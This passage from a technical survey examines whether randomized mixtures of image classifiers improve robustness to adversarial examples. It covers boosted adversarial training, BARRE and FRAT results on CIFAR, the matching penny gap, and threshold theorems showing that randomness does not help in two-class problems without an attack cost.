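The first such method was Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which Pinot and colleagues based on their theorem about mixtures of two classifiers. It trains a network h₁ by ordinary adversarial training, computes adversarial examples against h₁, and trains a second network h₂ on those examples in the normal way. The mixture uses h₂ with probability 0.2, a value found by trying several. Against a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, the mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 0.40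 and 0.26. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10. Pinot and colleagues warn that the method has no certified guarantee and that better attacks always exist.

The accuracy of 0.55 seems too high, because an attack designed for the mixture should do at least as much damage as one that ignores h₂ and targets only h₁. If h₁ is as robust as the single network in the comparison, it keeps an accuracy of 0.42 under that simpler attack. Even if h₂ then classifies every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy is at most 0.8 · 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536. For the largest budget in the paper's tests with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the same calculation gives at most 0.48, but the reported accuracy was 0.53.

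*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that these mixtures were weaker than reported under an attack that deals with the two networks one at a time. The original attack followed the gradient of the networks' average loss, which can lead to a point that fools neither network, even where the attacker could have fooled either one alone.

### Training the networks and the weights together

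Meunier and colleagues used a heuristic to extend their algorithms to neural networks. At most steps, the algorithm picks one network at random and trains it on attacks against the whole mixture. Occasionally, it updates the mixture weights. Because the loss isn't convex in a network's parameters, the bound for fixed classifiers doesn't apply.

They trained mixtures of up to five ResNet18 networks, a standard image architecture, on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point in accuracy under attack, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setup and wrote that precise conclusions were difficult because the experiments were so computationally demanding.

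The choice of attack changed which version of their five-network mixture appeared most robust. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it was the version from epoch 198 of training. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps, that version had an accuracy of 45.3%, while the version from epoch 101 had 47.6%.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* proposes Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), an algorithm with a convergence proof. In each round, the algorithm updates every network with a gradient step to reduce its loss on the current adversarial examples. It then multiplies each network's weight by exp(−η′ · loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With η′ = 1, two equally weighted networks with losses of 0.4 and 0.6 would get new weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The attacker uses PGD with added noise, which approximates drawing a perturbation from the smoothed best response.

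In the theoretical version, the attacker responds to the average of all mixtures so far. Averaging is important because players who always respond to the latest move can cycle, as in matching pennies, while their average behavior converges. The image experiments used only the latest mixture to save memory and time.

The proof shows that the average strategies approach an equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T, where T is now the running time. It applies to an idealized continuous-time process with a distribution over infinitely many networks. The loss must be bounded and differentiable with a limited slope, which excludes the 0–1 loss. The network parameters must form a compact set without a boundary, such as the surface of a sphere. The starting distribution must have positive density everywhere on this set, which excludes any finite collection of networks. The attacker must also solve the smoothed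 problem exactly at every moment.

The theorem is further weakened by a condition on the networks' learning rate, which must shrink like 1/T² to get the rate of 1/T. Over the whole run, each network's parameters then move a distance of order 1/T, which is almost nothing when T is large. The proof therefore covers a process that mostly reweights the initial networks, whereas FRAT's four networks start out random and owe their accuracy to training.

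### How the trained mixtures compare

The FRAT paper retrained the earlier methods and tested them all with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. AutoPGD ran once on the cross-entropy loss and once on a loss that compares the true class's score with the scores of the other classes. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last two mixtures each contain four networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy attack | CIFAR-10, both attacks | CIFAR-100, both attacks |
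|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.6 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| BAT | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Mixture of Meunier and colleagues | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.3 | 24.2 |
| FRAT | 81.6 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 |

BAT has the highest accuracy against the cross-entropy attack, which uses the same loss as its own training, and the lowest once the other attack is added. The advantage that Meunier and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 doesn't reappear here. FRAT beats the single network by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, but a training step takes 3.19 seconds instead of 0.72. This test is also limited because it adapts a standard attack to mixtures instead of using one designed for them.

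Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, used such an attack, the one that had exposed BAT. Their training method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network. It copies this network, trains the copy on attacks against the mixture of both, and repeats the process for each further network. A subgradient method close to the oracle algorithm updates the weights along the way. As a control, they also mixed networks that had gone through ordinary adversarial training separately, from different random starting points. These are the accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10, in percent:

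| Architecture | One network | Separately trained mixture | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 networks) | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 (5 networks) | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 (4 networks) | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

These gains of 3.4 to 5.4 points are better evidence for mixtures than the earlier results, because the attack was built for this kind of defense. Most of the gain comes simply from using a mixture. For ResNet-18, mixing separately trained networks gives 2.7 of the 3.4 points, although they aren't trained to fail on different inputs.

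Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared BARRE with a deterministic ensemble, which runs all its networks and averages their scores. With four ResNet-18 networks, the ensemble's accuracy under attack was 52.15%, practically the same as BARRE's 52.13%. The mixture runs only one network per image, so it needs a quarter of the computation but just as much memory. In these 2023 results, drawing a network at random therefore reduced computation but did not improve robustness over a deterministic ensemble of the same size.

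The weights can also matter. When Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from a five-network MobileNetV1 ensemble designed for averaging, equal weights gave 48.05% and the optimized weights, which dropped the last network, gave 48.91%.

### Attackers who can try again

Each of these accuracies is the average result for a single random draw of the classifier. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) objects that many attackers can submit the same input again. Its concern is with systems where queries are easy to make and one success is valuable. Such an attacker only needs to know whether the last attempt worked.

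If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability c, and each attempt triggers a new draw, it withstands N attempts with probability cᴺ. When c is 1/2, an attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.75 in two attempts and 0.999 in ten. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues compare a randomized defense with a version of itself that fixes the random choice once. Averaged over inputs and fixed choices, the two are equally accurate on a single attempt, and the randomized one does worse from the second attempt on. For a particular input, however, an unlucky fixed choice can be wrong every time.

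With enough attempts, the attacker succeeds at every data point where they can fool at least one classifier in the mixture, however small its weight. The mixture is then no more robust than its least robust member, and usually less. BAT does particularly badly by this measure because, as Dbouk and Shanbhag note, its second network, h₂, has no robustness of its own. An attacker who aims only at h₂, which has a weight of 0.2, succeeds within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

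Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. As the number of attempts grew, the randomized version became less accurate than a version that reuses the same noise, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. Voting makes most answers nearly certain, so a mixture that draws one network per input should lose more accuracy.

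Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness helps against an attacker with full access to the model. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once the vote included five copies. For a defense that removes perturbations with a diffusion model, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, while alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the deterministic part and recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because it makes defenses harder to test. The 21-point drop is still large, and the experiment can't separate real protection from noise interfering with the attack. Neither defense is a mixture in the game's sense, where the single draw is itself the strategy.

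To prevent retries, a defender could use a secret function of the input to choose the classifier, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel by an invisible amount.

The objection is compatible with the theorems because the two concern different quantities. The game's payoff is the long-run error rate, counting each attacked input once. That is the right measure if harm grows in proportion to the number of successes and each attempt uses some of the attacker's resources. A spammer who pays for 1,000 messages gets all of them through a filter they can always fool, but only about 500 through one they can fool half the time. The average is also the right measure for a system that blocks an account after one failed attempt.

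The error probability per attempt is the wrong measure if an attacker needs only one success and failed attempts carry no penalty, as when someone uploads a banned video until the filter accepts it, or tests malware against a scanner before releasing it. In these cases, the defender should compare classifiers by the chance that an attacker ever succeeds. If the system allows a fixed number of attempts, the defender should use the chance of success within that number. For example, if a system locks users out after three independent attempts, an error probability of 1/2 per attempt gives the attacker a 0.875 chance of success.

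## When mixing beats the best classifier in a limited family

Mixing f₁ and f₂ lowers the adversarial risk in the three-point example, but mixing two other classifiers might not. The result depends on whether a single perturbation can fool both classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used this idea to derive an exact condition for when a mixture beats every classifier in its family. The condition holds for any number of classes and assumes that the attacker is not penalized for moving points.

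### The matching penny gap

Take a mixture μ and a labeled data point (x, y). A classifier is vulnerable at this point if it gives some x′ within ε of x a label other than y. Let V(x, y) be the share of the mixture that is vulnerable, where each classifier counts with its weight. The classifiers in this share may fail at different places, so a single perturbation may fool only some of them. Let S(x, y) be the largest share that one perturbation can fool. (If no perturbation attains the largest share, S is the supremum.) The matching penny gap at the point is

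π(x, y) = V(x, y) − S(x, y).

Suppose the mixture uses two classifiers with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the attacker can fool either one, but no single perturbation fools both. Then V = 1, S = 0.7 and the gap is 0.3. As in matching pennies, the attacker has to guess which classifier the defender will draw, and does best to guess the one with the larger weight. The gap is zero if some perturbation fools both classifiers, or if at most one is vulnerable.

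Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that the expected gap is exactly what a mixture gains over the average of its members:

Rε(μ) = E[ Rε(f) ] − E[ π(x, y) ],

where the first average is over classifiers f drawn from μ and the second is over the data.

The proof computes the averages of V and S separately. A single classifier's adversarial risk is the share of the data at which it is vulnerable. Averaging this risk over the mixture gives the probability that a classifier drawn from the mixture is vulnerable at a random data point. Averaging V over the data gives the same probability, because the order of averaging doesn't matter, so E[V] is the members' average risk. An attacker facing the mixture must choose x′ before the classifier is drawn, and so picks a perturbation that fools the largest share of the mixture. E[S] is therefore the mixture's adversarial risk, and subtracting gives the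 formula.

An attacker who saw each draw would achieve the members' average risk, so the expected gap measures how much the defender gains by keeping the draw secret.

Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk of any single classifier in the family, or the infimum if none attains it. The formula shows that a mixture has a risk below R* if and only if

E[ π(x, y) ] > E[ Rε(f) ] − R*.

The right side is the penalty for including classifiers worse than the best one. It is never negative, so a mixture with no gap can't beat the best classifier. If every classifier in the mixture attains R*, the penalty is zero and any positive gap is enough.

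### A gain from two linear classifiers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate the condition with four data points in the plane and a budget of ε = 1. The family contains all linear classifiers. Classifier A labels a point (u, v) positive when 0.825u + 0.565v + 0.537 > 0, and classifier B is its mirror image, with −0.825 in place of 0.825. The table gives the loss at each point under the best attack.

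| Point | Label | Share of data | A | B | Even mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A and B each have a risk of 1/3, and the mixture has a risk of 1/4. The difference of 1/12 comes entirely from the last point, which makes up a sixth of the data and where the mixture's risk is 1/2 lower. Fooling A there requires a perturbation (a, b) with 0.825a + 0.565b ≥ 0.593, and fooling B requires −0.825a + 0.565b ≥ 0.593. Adding the two inequalities gives b ≥ 1.05, which exceeds the budget, so no allowed perturbation fools both.

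The mixture beats every linear classifier, because they all have a risk of at least 1/3. A linear classifier that is vulnerable at (0, 1) has a risk of at least 1/2, and one that isn't must be vulnerable at two or more of the negative points, which gives it a risk of at least 1/3.

Equal risks alone are not enough for mixing to help. Classifier C, which labels points positive when v > −0.5, also has a risk of 1/3, because it misclassifies the two upper negative points and resists every attack on the other two. But the only point where A and C are both vulnerable is (2.7, 1.1), and both misclassify it without any perturbation. Their gap is zero everywhere, so every mixture of the two has a risk of exactly 1/3.

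The gain also depends on the restriction to linear classifiers. The positive point is more than 2ε from every negative one, so a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest data point has no adversarial risk.

### The largest and smallest possible gaps

In another example from the same paper, mixing lowers the risk from 1 to 0. All the data lie at the origin and are positive. The family contains one linear classifier for every direction, each with its boundary at distance exactly ε from the origin. Points on the boundary are classified as negative. Each classifier is correct at the origin but wrong at the one point where its boundary touches the ball of radius ε around the origin, so its adversarial risk is 1.

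No two of these classifiers fail at the same point, so a defender who mixes M of them with equal weights has a risk of 1/M. If the defender draws the direction uniformly, any given perturbation fools the drawn classifier with probability 0. Then V = 1 and S = 0, so the gap is as large as possible.

This perfect score depends on the boundaries only just touching the ball. In the plane, an attacker whose budget is 1% larger can fool about 4.5% of the uniform mixture with one perturbation, and an attacker with twice the budget can fool a third of it. The mixture still does much better than any single classifier in the family, which always fails. However, as in the three-point example, the family lacks a constant classifier, which would make no errors here.

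By contrast, no mixture beats the best classifier in a family with parallel decision boundaries, because the gap is zero everywhere. Each classifier in such a family labels as positive every point within some distance r of a fixed set A, and only r differs between classifiers. The attacker moves a negative point as close to A as the budget allows, and a positive point as far from A as the budget allows. In either case, this one perturbation fools every classifier that any permitted perturbation could fool.

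The argument works for any two-class family whose members compare one continuous score with different thresholds. The Gaussian example is such a family, with thresholds 0 and 0.5. Without an attack cost, the two classifiers have adversarial risks of 0.309 and 0.329, and the risk of mixing them with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is exactly the weighted average, 0.317. For the same reason, a defender gains nothing by randomizing the threshold of a single two-class network.

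### Why even weights are best for two classifiers

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out the case of two classifiers completely. Let R₁ and R₂ be their adversarial risks, and let s be the share of the data at which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. If the defender uses the first with probability p, the gap at each of these points is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The mixture's risk is therefore

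pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂ − s · min(p, 1 − p).

This is linear in p on each side of p = 1/2, so its minimum is at p = 0, 1/2 or 1. The even mixture has a risk of (R₁ + R₂ − s)/2, which is lower than both R₁ and R₂ exactly when s > |R₁ − R₂|. In the three-point example, both risks are 1 and s is 1/2, so the even mixture has a risk of 3/4.

The defender therefore never needs to tune the weights when mixing two classifiers. They can compare the even mixture with the better of the two classifiers and keep whichever has the lower risk. Vorobeychik and Li had found a similar rule for a different problem, in which the attacker queries the defender's classifier to reverse engineer it.

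Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker, which explains the apparent conflict between this result and the uneven weights in their theorem. In the Gaussian example with a mass penalty of λ = 0.1, the best mixture of the two thresholds gives the second one a weight of 0.1. With a larger weight, the attacker would gain more than the penalty from attacks aimed only at that threshold.

The share s can't exceed the smaller of the two risks, since both classifiers must be vulnerable at every matching-penny point. So if mixing helps, the mixture's risk is at least half the larger risk. This seriously limits Boosted Adversarial Training, because its second network is vulnerable at essentially every image. If the first network has the 0.42 accuracy under attack that Pinot and colleagues measured for a single adversarially trained network, the mixture's accuracy can't exceed 0.50 with any choice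 of weights, yet they reported 0.55. To beat the first network, the pair would need s above 0.42, so nearly three quarters of the images on which the first network is vulnerable would have to be matching-penny points.

### Limits for larger mixtures

For M classifiers with risks R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ R_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that every mixture satisfies

min over k of R_k/k ≤ Rε(μ) ≤ R_M.

The upper bound follows from the gap formula, since an average never exceeds its largest term. The bound can fail for a deterministic ensemble that averages scores. In an example from the paper, one linear classifier is robust only at the first of two data points, and another is robust only at the second. If the points are equally common, each classifier has a risk of 1/2, and so does any mixture. But each classifier is more confident about the point it gets wrong, so averaging their scores gives the wrong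 label at both points and a risk of 1.

The lower bound has a short proof. At every data point, the attacker can at least fool the vulnerable classifier with the largest weight. For any number t between 0 and 1, let k be the number of classifiers with a weight above t. Among any k classifiers, at least one has a risk of R_k or more, so the attacker gains more than t on at least a share R_k of the data. If c is the minimum in the bound, this share is at least ck. The integral of the share over t is at most the mixture's risk, and the integral of k is the sum of all the weights, which is 1. The mixture's risk is therefore at least c.

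Dbouk and Shanbhag also construct classifiers that attain this bound, so no tighter bound follows from the individual risks alone. Ten classifiers with a risk of 0.5 each could in principle form a mixture with a risk of 0.05, but only if no perturbation fools two of them at once.

A weak additional member can't improve the bound. As a rule of thumb for training, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest that adding classifier m + 1 leaves room for improvement only if its risk is at most (1 + 1/m) times that of classifier m. A second classifier may therefore have up to twice the risk of the first, but a fifth may have at most 25% more risk than the fourth. This condition is strictly necessary only for the second classifier.

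Mixing three classifiers can lower the risk below that of the best single classifier even when mixing any two cannot. Suppose that on half of the data, the attacker can fool either classifier 1 or both of the others, but not all three. On the other half, classifier 1 is robust, and the attacker can fool classifier 2 or 3 but not both. Classifier 1 then has a risk of 0.5, while the others each have a risk of 1. No mixture of two has a lower risk than classifier 1 alone, but weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 lower the risk to 0.375. Equal weights on all three would leave it at 0.5.

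Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for any three classifiers, at least one of ten mixtures is optimal. These are the three single classifiers, the three equally weighted pairs, the equally weighted mixture of all three, and the three mixtures with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For larger mixtures the list of candidates becomes too long, so they use their subgradient method instead.

### The gap in trained networks

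The gap formula also shows where the gains of trained mixtures come from. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured the accuracy of every member network under attack, so the difference between a mixture's accuracy and the average of its members estimates the expected gap. These are the figures for evenly weighted mixtures on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points:

| Architecture | Training | Average member | Mixture | Estimated gap |
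|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 networks) | separate | 42.1 | 45.8 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-20 (5 networks) | BARRE | 39.8 | 47.4 | 7.5 |
| MobileNetV1 (5 networks) | separate | 46.4 | 49.6 | 3.2 |
| MobileNetV1 (5 networks) | BARRE | 42.3 | 49.9 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-18 (4 networks) | separate | 48.6 | 51.4 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-18 (4 networks) | BARRE | 46.0 | 52.1 | 6.1 |

BARRE roughly doubles the gap, but its individual networks are weaker, which cancels most of the benefit. With MobileNetV1, the gap grows by 4.4 points while the average member gets 4.1 points worse. Separately trained networks have nearly equal risks, so almost all of their gap is a gain over the best member.

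A defender who wants a good mixture therefore needs classifiers that have similarly low risks and fail under different perturbations. To achieve both, BARRE trains each new network on attacks against a mixture that includes it, while Boosted Adversarial Training trains the second network on attacks against only the first. A stronger training attack doesn't necessarily help. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a pair of ResNet-20 networks with the attack they used for testing, accuracy under attack rose on the training images but fell on the test images.

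The measured gaps are much smaller than the bound allows. The mixture of five ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE reached 47.4% accuracy under attack, while the bound permits 87%. The mixture could not have exceeded 76.3%, its accuracy on unperturbed images, because an attack can't raise accuracy. The rest of the shortfall reflects how often a perturbation made for one network also fools the others.

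Low correlation between models' failures under an attack on one of them doesn't establish a large matching penny gap, because an attacker who knows all the models looks for inputs on which they fail together. Work on diverse models sometimes avoids this problem by assuming that the models fail independently on an adversarial input. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies collections of models with nearly equal accuracy and proves that, under this assumption, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of models. The paper also gives a version for correlated failures.

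### Why the condition is hard to check

To compute the gap at an image, the defender needs to know the largest share of the mixture that one perturbation can fool. An attack on the mixture gives only a lower bound on this share, so a weak attack makes the gap look too large. For the separately trained ResNet-20 mixture, a version of PGD that follows the average loss left an accuracy of 49.3%, compared with the members' average of 42.1%. This suggests a gap of 7.2 points, nearly twice the 3.7 found with the strongest attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag lowered the accuracy from 46.7% to 45.8% just by randomizing the order in which an attack handles the networks.

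Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, showed when it is hard to find the best attack on a set of linear classifiers. The outputs of n two-class classifiers divide the input space into at most 2ⁿ convex regions, and the attacker can look for the nearest point in each. This is feasible for a small, fixed n, but the general problem is NP-complete. If some perturbation fools all the classifiers at once, gradient descent on a convex loss efficiently finds a nearly optimal attack. The hard cases are those where no perturbation fools all of them, which include every matching-penny point at which all the classifiers are vulnerable.

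For neural networks, the regions are not convex and this guarantee no longer holds. A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at an image, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust there. Errors of a few points can change the conclusion about whether the condition holds, since the best mixtures in the table beat their best member by only 3.4 to 5.4 points. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) write that most randomized classifiers turned out to be less robust than their designers first claimed.

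## Why two-class problems do not need randomness when every classifier is allowed

Mixing lowered the adversarial risk in the three-point and four-point examples only because the family lacked a deterministic classifier that would have done even better. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that this is always the reason when there are two classes and no attack cost, because the defender can build from any randomized classifier a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is at least as low. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) defines the randomization gap as the lowest adversarial risk of deterministic classifiers minus that of randomized ones when all classifiers are allowed, and this gap is zero with two classes.

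### The threshold theorem

Call the classes 0 and 1, and let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers 1 at x. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier hα that answers 1 where h(x) > α and 0 elsewhere. The theorem states that

Rε(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ Rε(hα) dα ≥ inf over α of Rε(hα).

The integral is the average adversarial risk of the threshold classifiers. An average is never below its smallest term, which gives the right-hand inequality.

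The left-hand one follows from looking at one data point at a time. Take a point x of class 0, and let s be the supremum of h within distance ε of x. The randomized classifier errs at x′ with probability h(x′), so its loss under attack is s. The attacker can fool hα exactly when h exceeds α somewhere within distance ε of x, which means α < s. These thresholds make up a share s of the interval from 0 to 1, so the average loss of the threshold classifiers is also s.

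For a point of class 1, let i be the infimum of h over the points the attacker can reach. The randomized classifier's loss is 1 − i. The attacker can fool hα for every α above i and for no α below it, so the average loss of hα over α is also 1 − i. Averaging over the data completes the proof.

This argument gives an equality, not just an inequality. The losses can differ only at the threshold α = i, depending on whether h attains its infimum, and a single threshold doesn't affect the average. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the equality only for an h that is continuous or takes finitely many values. Those conditions make the losses match at every threshold, which equality of the averages doesn't require. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, had already proved a corresponding equality without these conditions, for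 an attacker who must move points by strictly less than ε.

Drawing α uniformly and answering with hα gives each label the same probability as h does, so h is a mixture of its threshold classifiers. Their decision regions are nested, like those of classifiers with parallel boundaries, and a mixture of nested classifiers has no matching penny gap. The risk of h therefore equals the average risk of its threshold classifiers.

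The equality also implies that if h attains the minimum risk, so does hα for almost every α. No hα can have a risk below the minimum, so their risks can average to the minimum only if almost all of them equal it. Bungert and colleagues use this step to turn an optimal randomized classifier into an optimal deterministic one.

The proof works only for two classes, because with more classes a single number can't describe the classifier's answer at each point. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) notes that the equivalence between deterministic and randomized classifiers can fail when there are more than two classes.

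### Mixtures become weighted votes

Suppose h draws classifier k with probability pₖ. Then h(x) is the sum of pₖ over the classifiers that output 1 at x, and hα outputs 1 when this sum exceeds α. To use hα, the defender runs all the classifiers and takes a weighted vote, as boosting algorithms do, instead of running one at random.

With two equally weighted classifiers, the total weight of positive votes is 0, 1/2 or 1. A threshold below 1/2 requires at least one positive vote, so the positive region of hα is the union of the two classifiers' positive regions. A threshold of 1/2 or more requires both votes, which gives the intersection. The mixture's risk is the average of the risks of the union and intersection classifiers.

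In the four-point example, the classifiers A and B label overlapping half-planes positive. Their union contains both upper negative points, and the attacker can push the lower negative point into it, so the union has a risk of 1/2. The intersection, which labels a point positive only when A and B both do, has a risk of 0. This is because the positive point is more than ε inside both half-planes, each upper negative point is more than ε outside one of them, and no permitted perturbation moves the lower negative point into both. The average of the two risks is 1/4, which is also the risk of tossing a coin between A and B, so the defender does better by always using the intersection.

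The three-point example works the same way. The positive regions of f₁ and f₂ don't overlap, so their intersection is empty. The classifier it defines always outputs "negative" and has a risk of 1/2. The classifier defined by their union has a risk of 1, so the average of the two risks is 3/4.

Bungert and colleagues proved that the risks of a union and an intersection never add up to more than the risks of the two original classifiers:

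Rε(A ∪ B) + Rε(A ∩ B) ≤ Rε(A) + Rε(B).

By the threshold theorem, the left side is twice the even mixture's risk. By the gap formula, the right side is twice the sum of that risk and the expected matching penny gap. The right side therefore exceeds the left by twice the expected gap. In the four-point example, the left side is 1/2, the right side is 2/3, and the expected gap is 1/12. If A and B both attain the lowest risk of any classifier, the two sides must be equal, so the expected gap between them is zero.

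M equally weighted classifiers give only M voting rules to compare, from "at least one positive vote" to "all votes positive". Unequal weights can produce more rules, but always fewer than 2ᴹ.

The best rule is not always a majority vote. Suppose all the data are negative, and at each point the attacker can make any two of three classifiers answer "positive" but never all three. The mixture has a risk of 2/3 and a majority vote has a risk of 1, but a rule that answers "positive" only when all three classifiers do has a risk of 0.

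The theorem also does not cover averaging the classifiers' scores, and Dbouk and Shanbhag gave an example in which averaging does worse than the mixture. Their deterministic ensemble matched their mixture on CIFAR-10, but the theorem does not explain this result because the ensemble averaged scores and the data have ten classes.

### Input noise becomes smoothing with an adjustable threshold

Another common randomized defense adds random noise η to the input and passes the result to a fixed classifier f. Here h(x) is the probability that f(x + η) = 1. The classifier hα outputs 1 if this probability exceeds α, and with α = 1/2 it is the classifier used in randomized smoothing.

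In the Gaussian example without an attack cost, suppose f is the threshold at 0 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The attacker shifts the positives to a mean of 0.5, and the noise raises their variance from 1 to 2, so the noisy classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.362. Smoothing with α = 1/2 averages over the noise and recovers the threshold at 0, which has a risk of 0.309.

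The theorem guarantees that some threshold α does at least as well as the noisy classifier, but that threshold may not be 1/2. If the attacker can raise h to 0.6 at every negative point, the noisy classifier errs on 60% of the negatives, while ordinary smoothing, which uses α = 1/2, errs on all of them. Adjusting α also helps when one class is more common. If 80% of the data in the Gaussian example are positive, smoothing with α = 1/2 still has a risk of 0.309, but α = 0.083 moves the decision boundary to about −1.39 and lowers the risk to 0.186.

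Gaussian smoothing also comes with a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it as turning class probabilities under noise into a deterministic guarantee. For noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, a point with h(x) = p > α keeps its positive label within a Euclidean distance of

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(α)),

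where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and α = 1/2, this distance is 0.32 for a point with p = 0.9, and by symmetry also for a negative point with p = 0.1. Lowering α to 0.2 increases it to 0.53 for the positive point and reduces it to 0.11 for the negative one.

### Families that mixing cannot improve

If a family contains every threshold classifier of its mixtures, the theorem implies that mixing can't lower its best adversarial risk. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a simpler condition for finite mixtures, which is that the union and intersection of any two of the family's positive regions are also positive regions of classifiers in the family.

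An extra positive vote never changes a weighted vote from positive to negative, so the positive region is a union of intersections, with one intersection for each group of classifiers whose total weight exceeds the threshold α. Suppose three classifiers with positive regions A₁, A₂ and A₃ have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α = 0.6. The weighted vote is positive if the first classifier and at least one other vote positive, so its positive region is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₃). A family of regions that contains A₁, A₂ and A₃ and is closed under unions and intersections also contains this region.

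The family of all measurable classifiers is closed, as is the family of rules that label points above some threshold on the real line as positive. The family of half-planes is not closed, because the intersection of two half-planes is usually a wedge. Closure is sufficient but not necessary for randomization to be unhelpful. For example, if some linear classifier has zero adversarial risk, mixing linear classifiers can't help.

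When the theorem of Meunier and colleagues applies, a closed family therefore has no duality gap, even if the defender must choose a single classifier. The attacker may still have to randomize.

Replacing a mixture with a vote requires a richer family of classifiers. A vote among linear classifiers can have a boundary with many corners, and choosing well from a richer family generally takes more training data. The intersection of two neural networks' positive regions is the region where the smaller of their two scores is positive. A larger network can compute the smaller score by running both networks and comparing their outputs, but a network of the original size may not be able to. A vote also has to run every network on each input, although it has the advantage of withstanding repeated attempts.

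### Why the argument fails when attacking has a cost

The theorem seems to conflict with the result of Pinot and colleagues that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. The difference comes from the penalty, not from a limited choice of classifiers. Their defender can use the sign of any continuous function, and this family is closed because the larger and the smaller of two continuous functions are also continuous.

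Consider a class-0 point x under the mass penalty, where each move costs the attacker λ. Against the randomized classifier, the attacker earns h(x) by leaving the point in place and up to s − λ by moving it. The penalized loss is therefore max(h(x), s − λ). Against a threshold classifier, the attacker's choice depends on α:

| Threshold | Share of thresholds | Attacker's best choice | Penalized loss |
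|---|---|---|---|
| α below h(x) | h(x) | leave the point, already misclassified | 1 |
| α between h(x) and s | s − h(x) | move the point | 1 − λ |
| α above s | 1 − s | leave the point, out of reach | 0 |

The average loss over thresholds is h(x) + (1 − λ)(s − h(x)). With h(x) = 0, s = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the randomized classifier has a loss of 0.3 and the threshold classifiers have an average loss of 0.4, which reverses the inequality in the theorem.

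An attacker who knows the threshold incurs the penalty for perturbing an input only when the perturbation will succeed, while an attacker facing the randomized classifier incurs it whether or not the perturbation succeeds. Without a penalty, knowing the threshold does not help the attacker, because the same perturbation works against every threshold classifier that the attacker can fool.

This calculation shows where the averaging proof fails, but it doesn't prove that mixing helps. At this one point, any threshold above 0.5 has a loss of 0, lower than the randomized classifier's 0.3. Mixing helps only if no single classifier does as well over all the data.

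In the Gaussian example with λ = 0.5, the mixture of the thresholds at 0 and 0.5 had a penalized risk of 0.185, lower than that of either threshold alone (0.234 and 0.258). The theorem rules out such an improvement when λ = 0.

The same formulas bound the gain from randomness. The average over thresholds exceeds the randomized loss by λ(1 − s + h(x)) if s − h(x) is at least λ, and by (1 − λ)(s − h(x)) otherwise. Neither amount is more than λ(1 − λ), and points of class 1 give the same bound. Under the mass penalty, therefore, no randomized classifier can beat the best deterministic one by more than λ(1 − λ), which is less than one percentage point at λ = 0.01. The two results agree as the penalty goes to zero.

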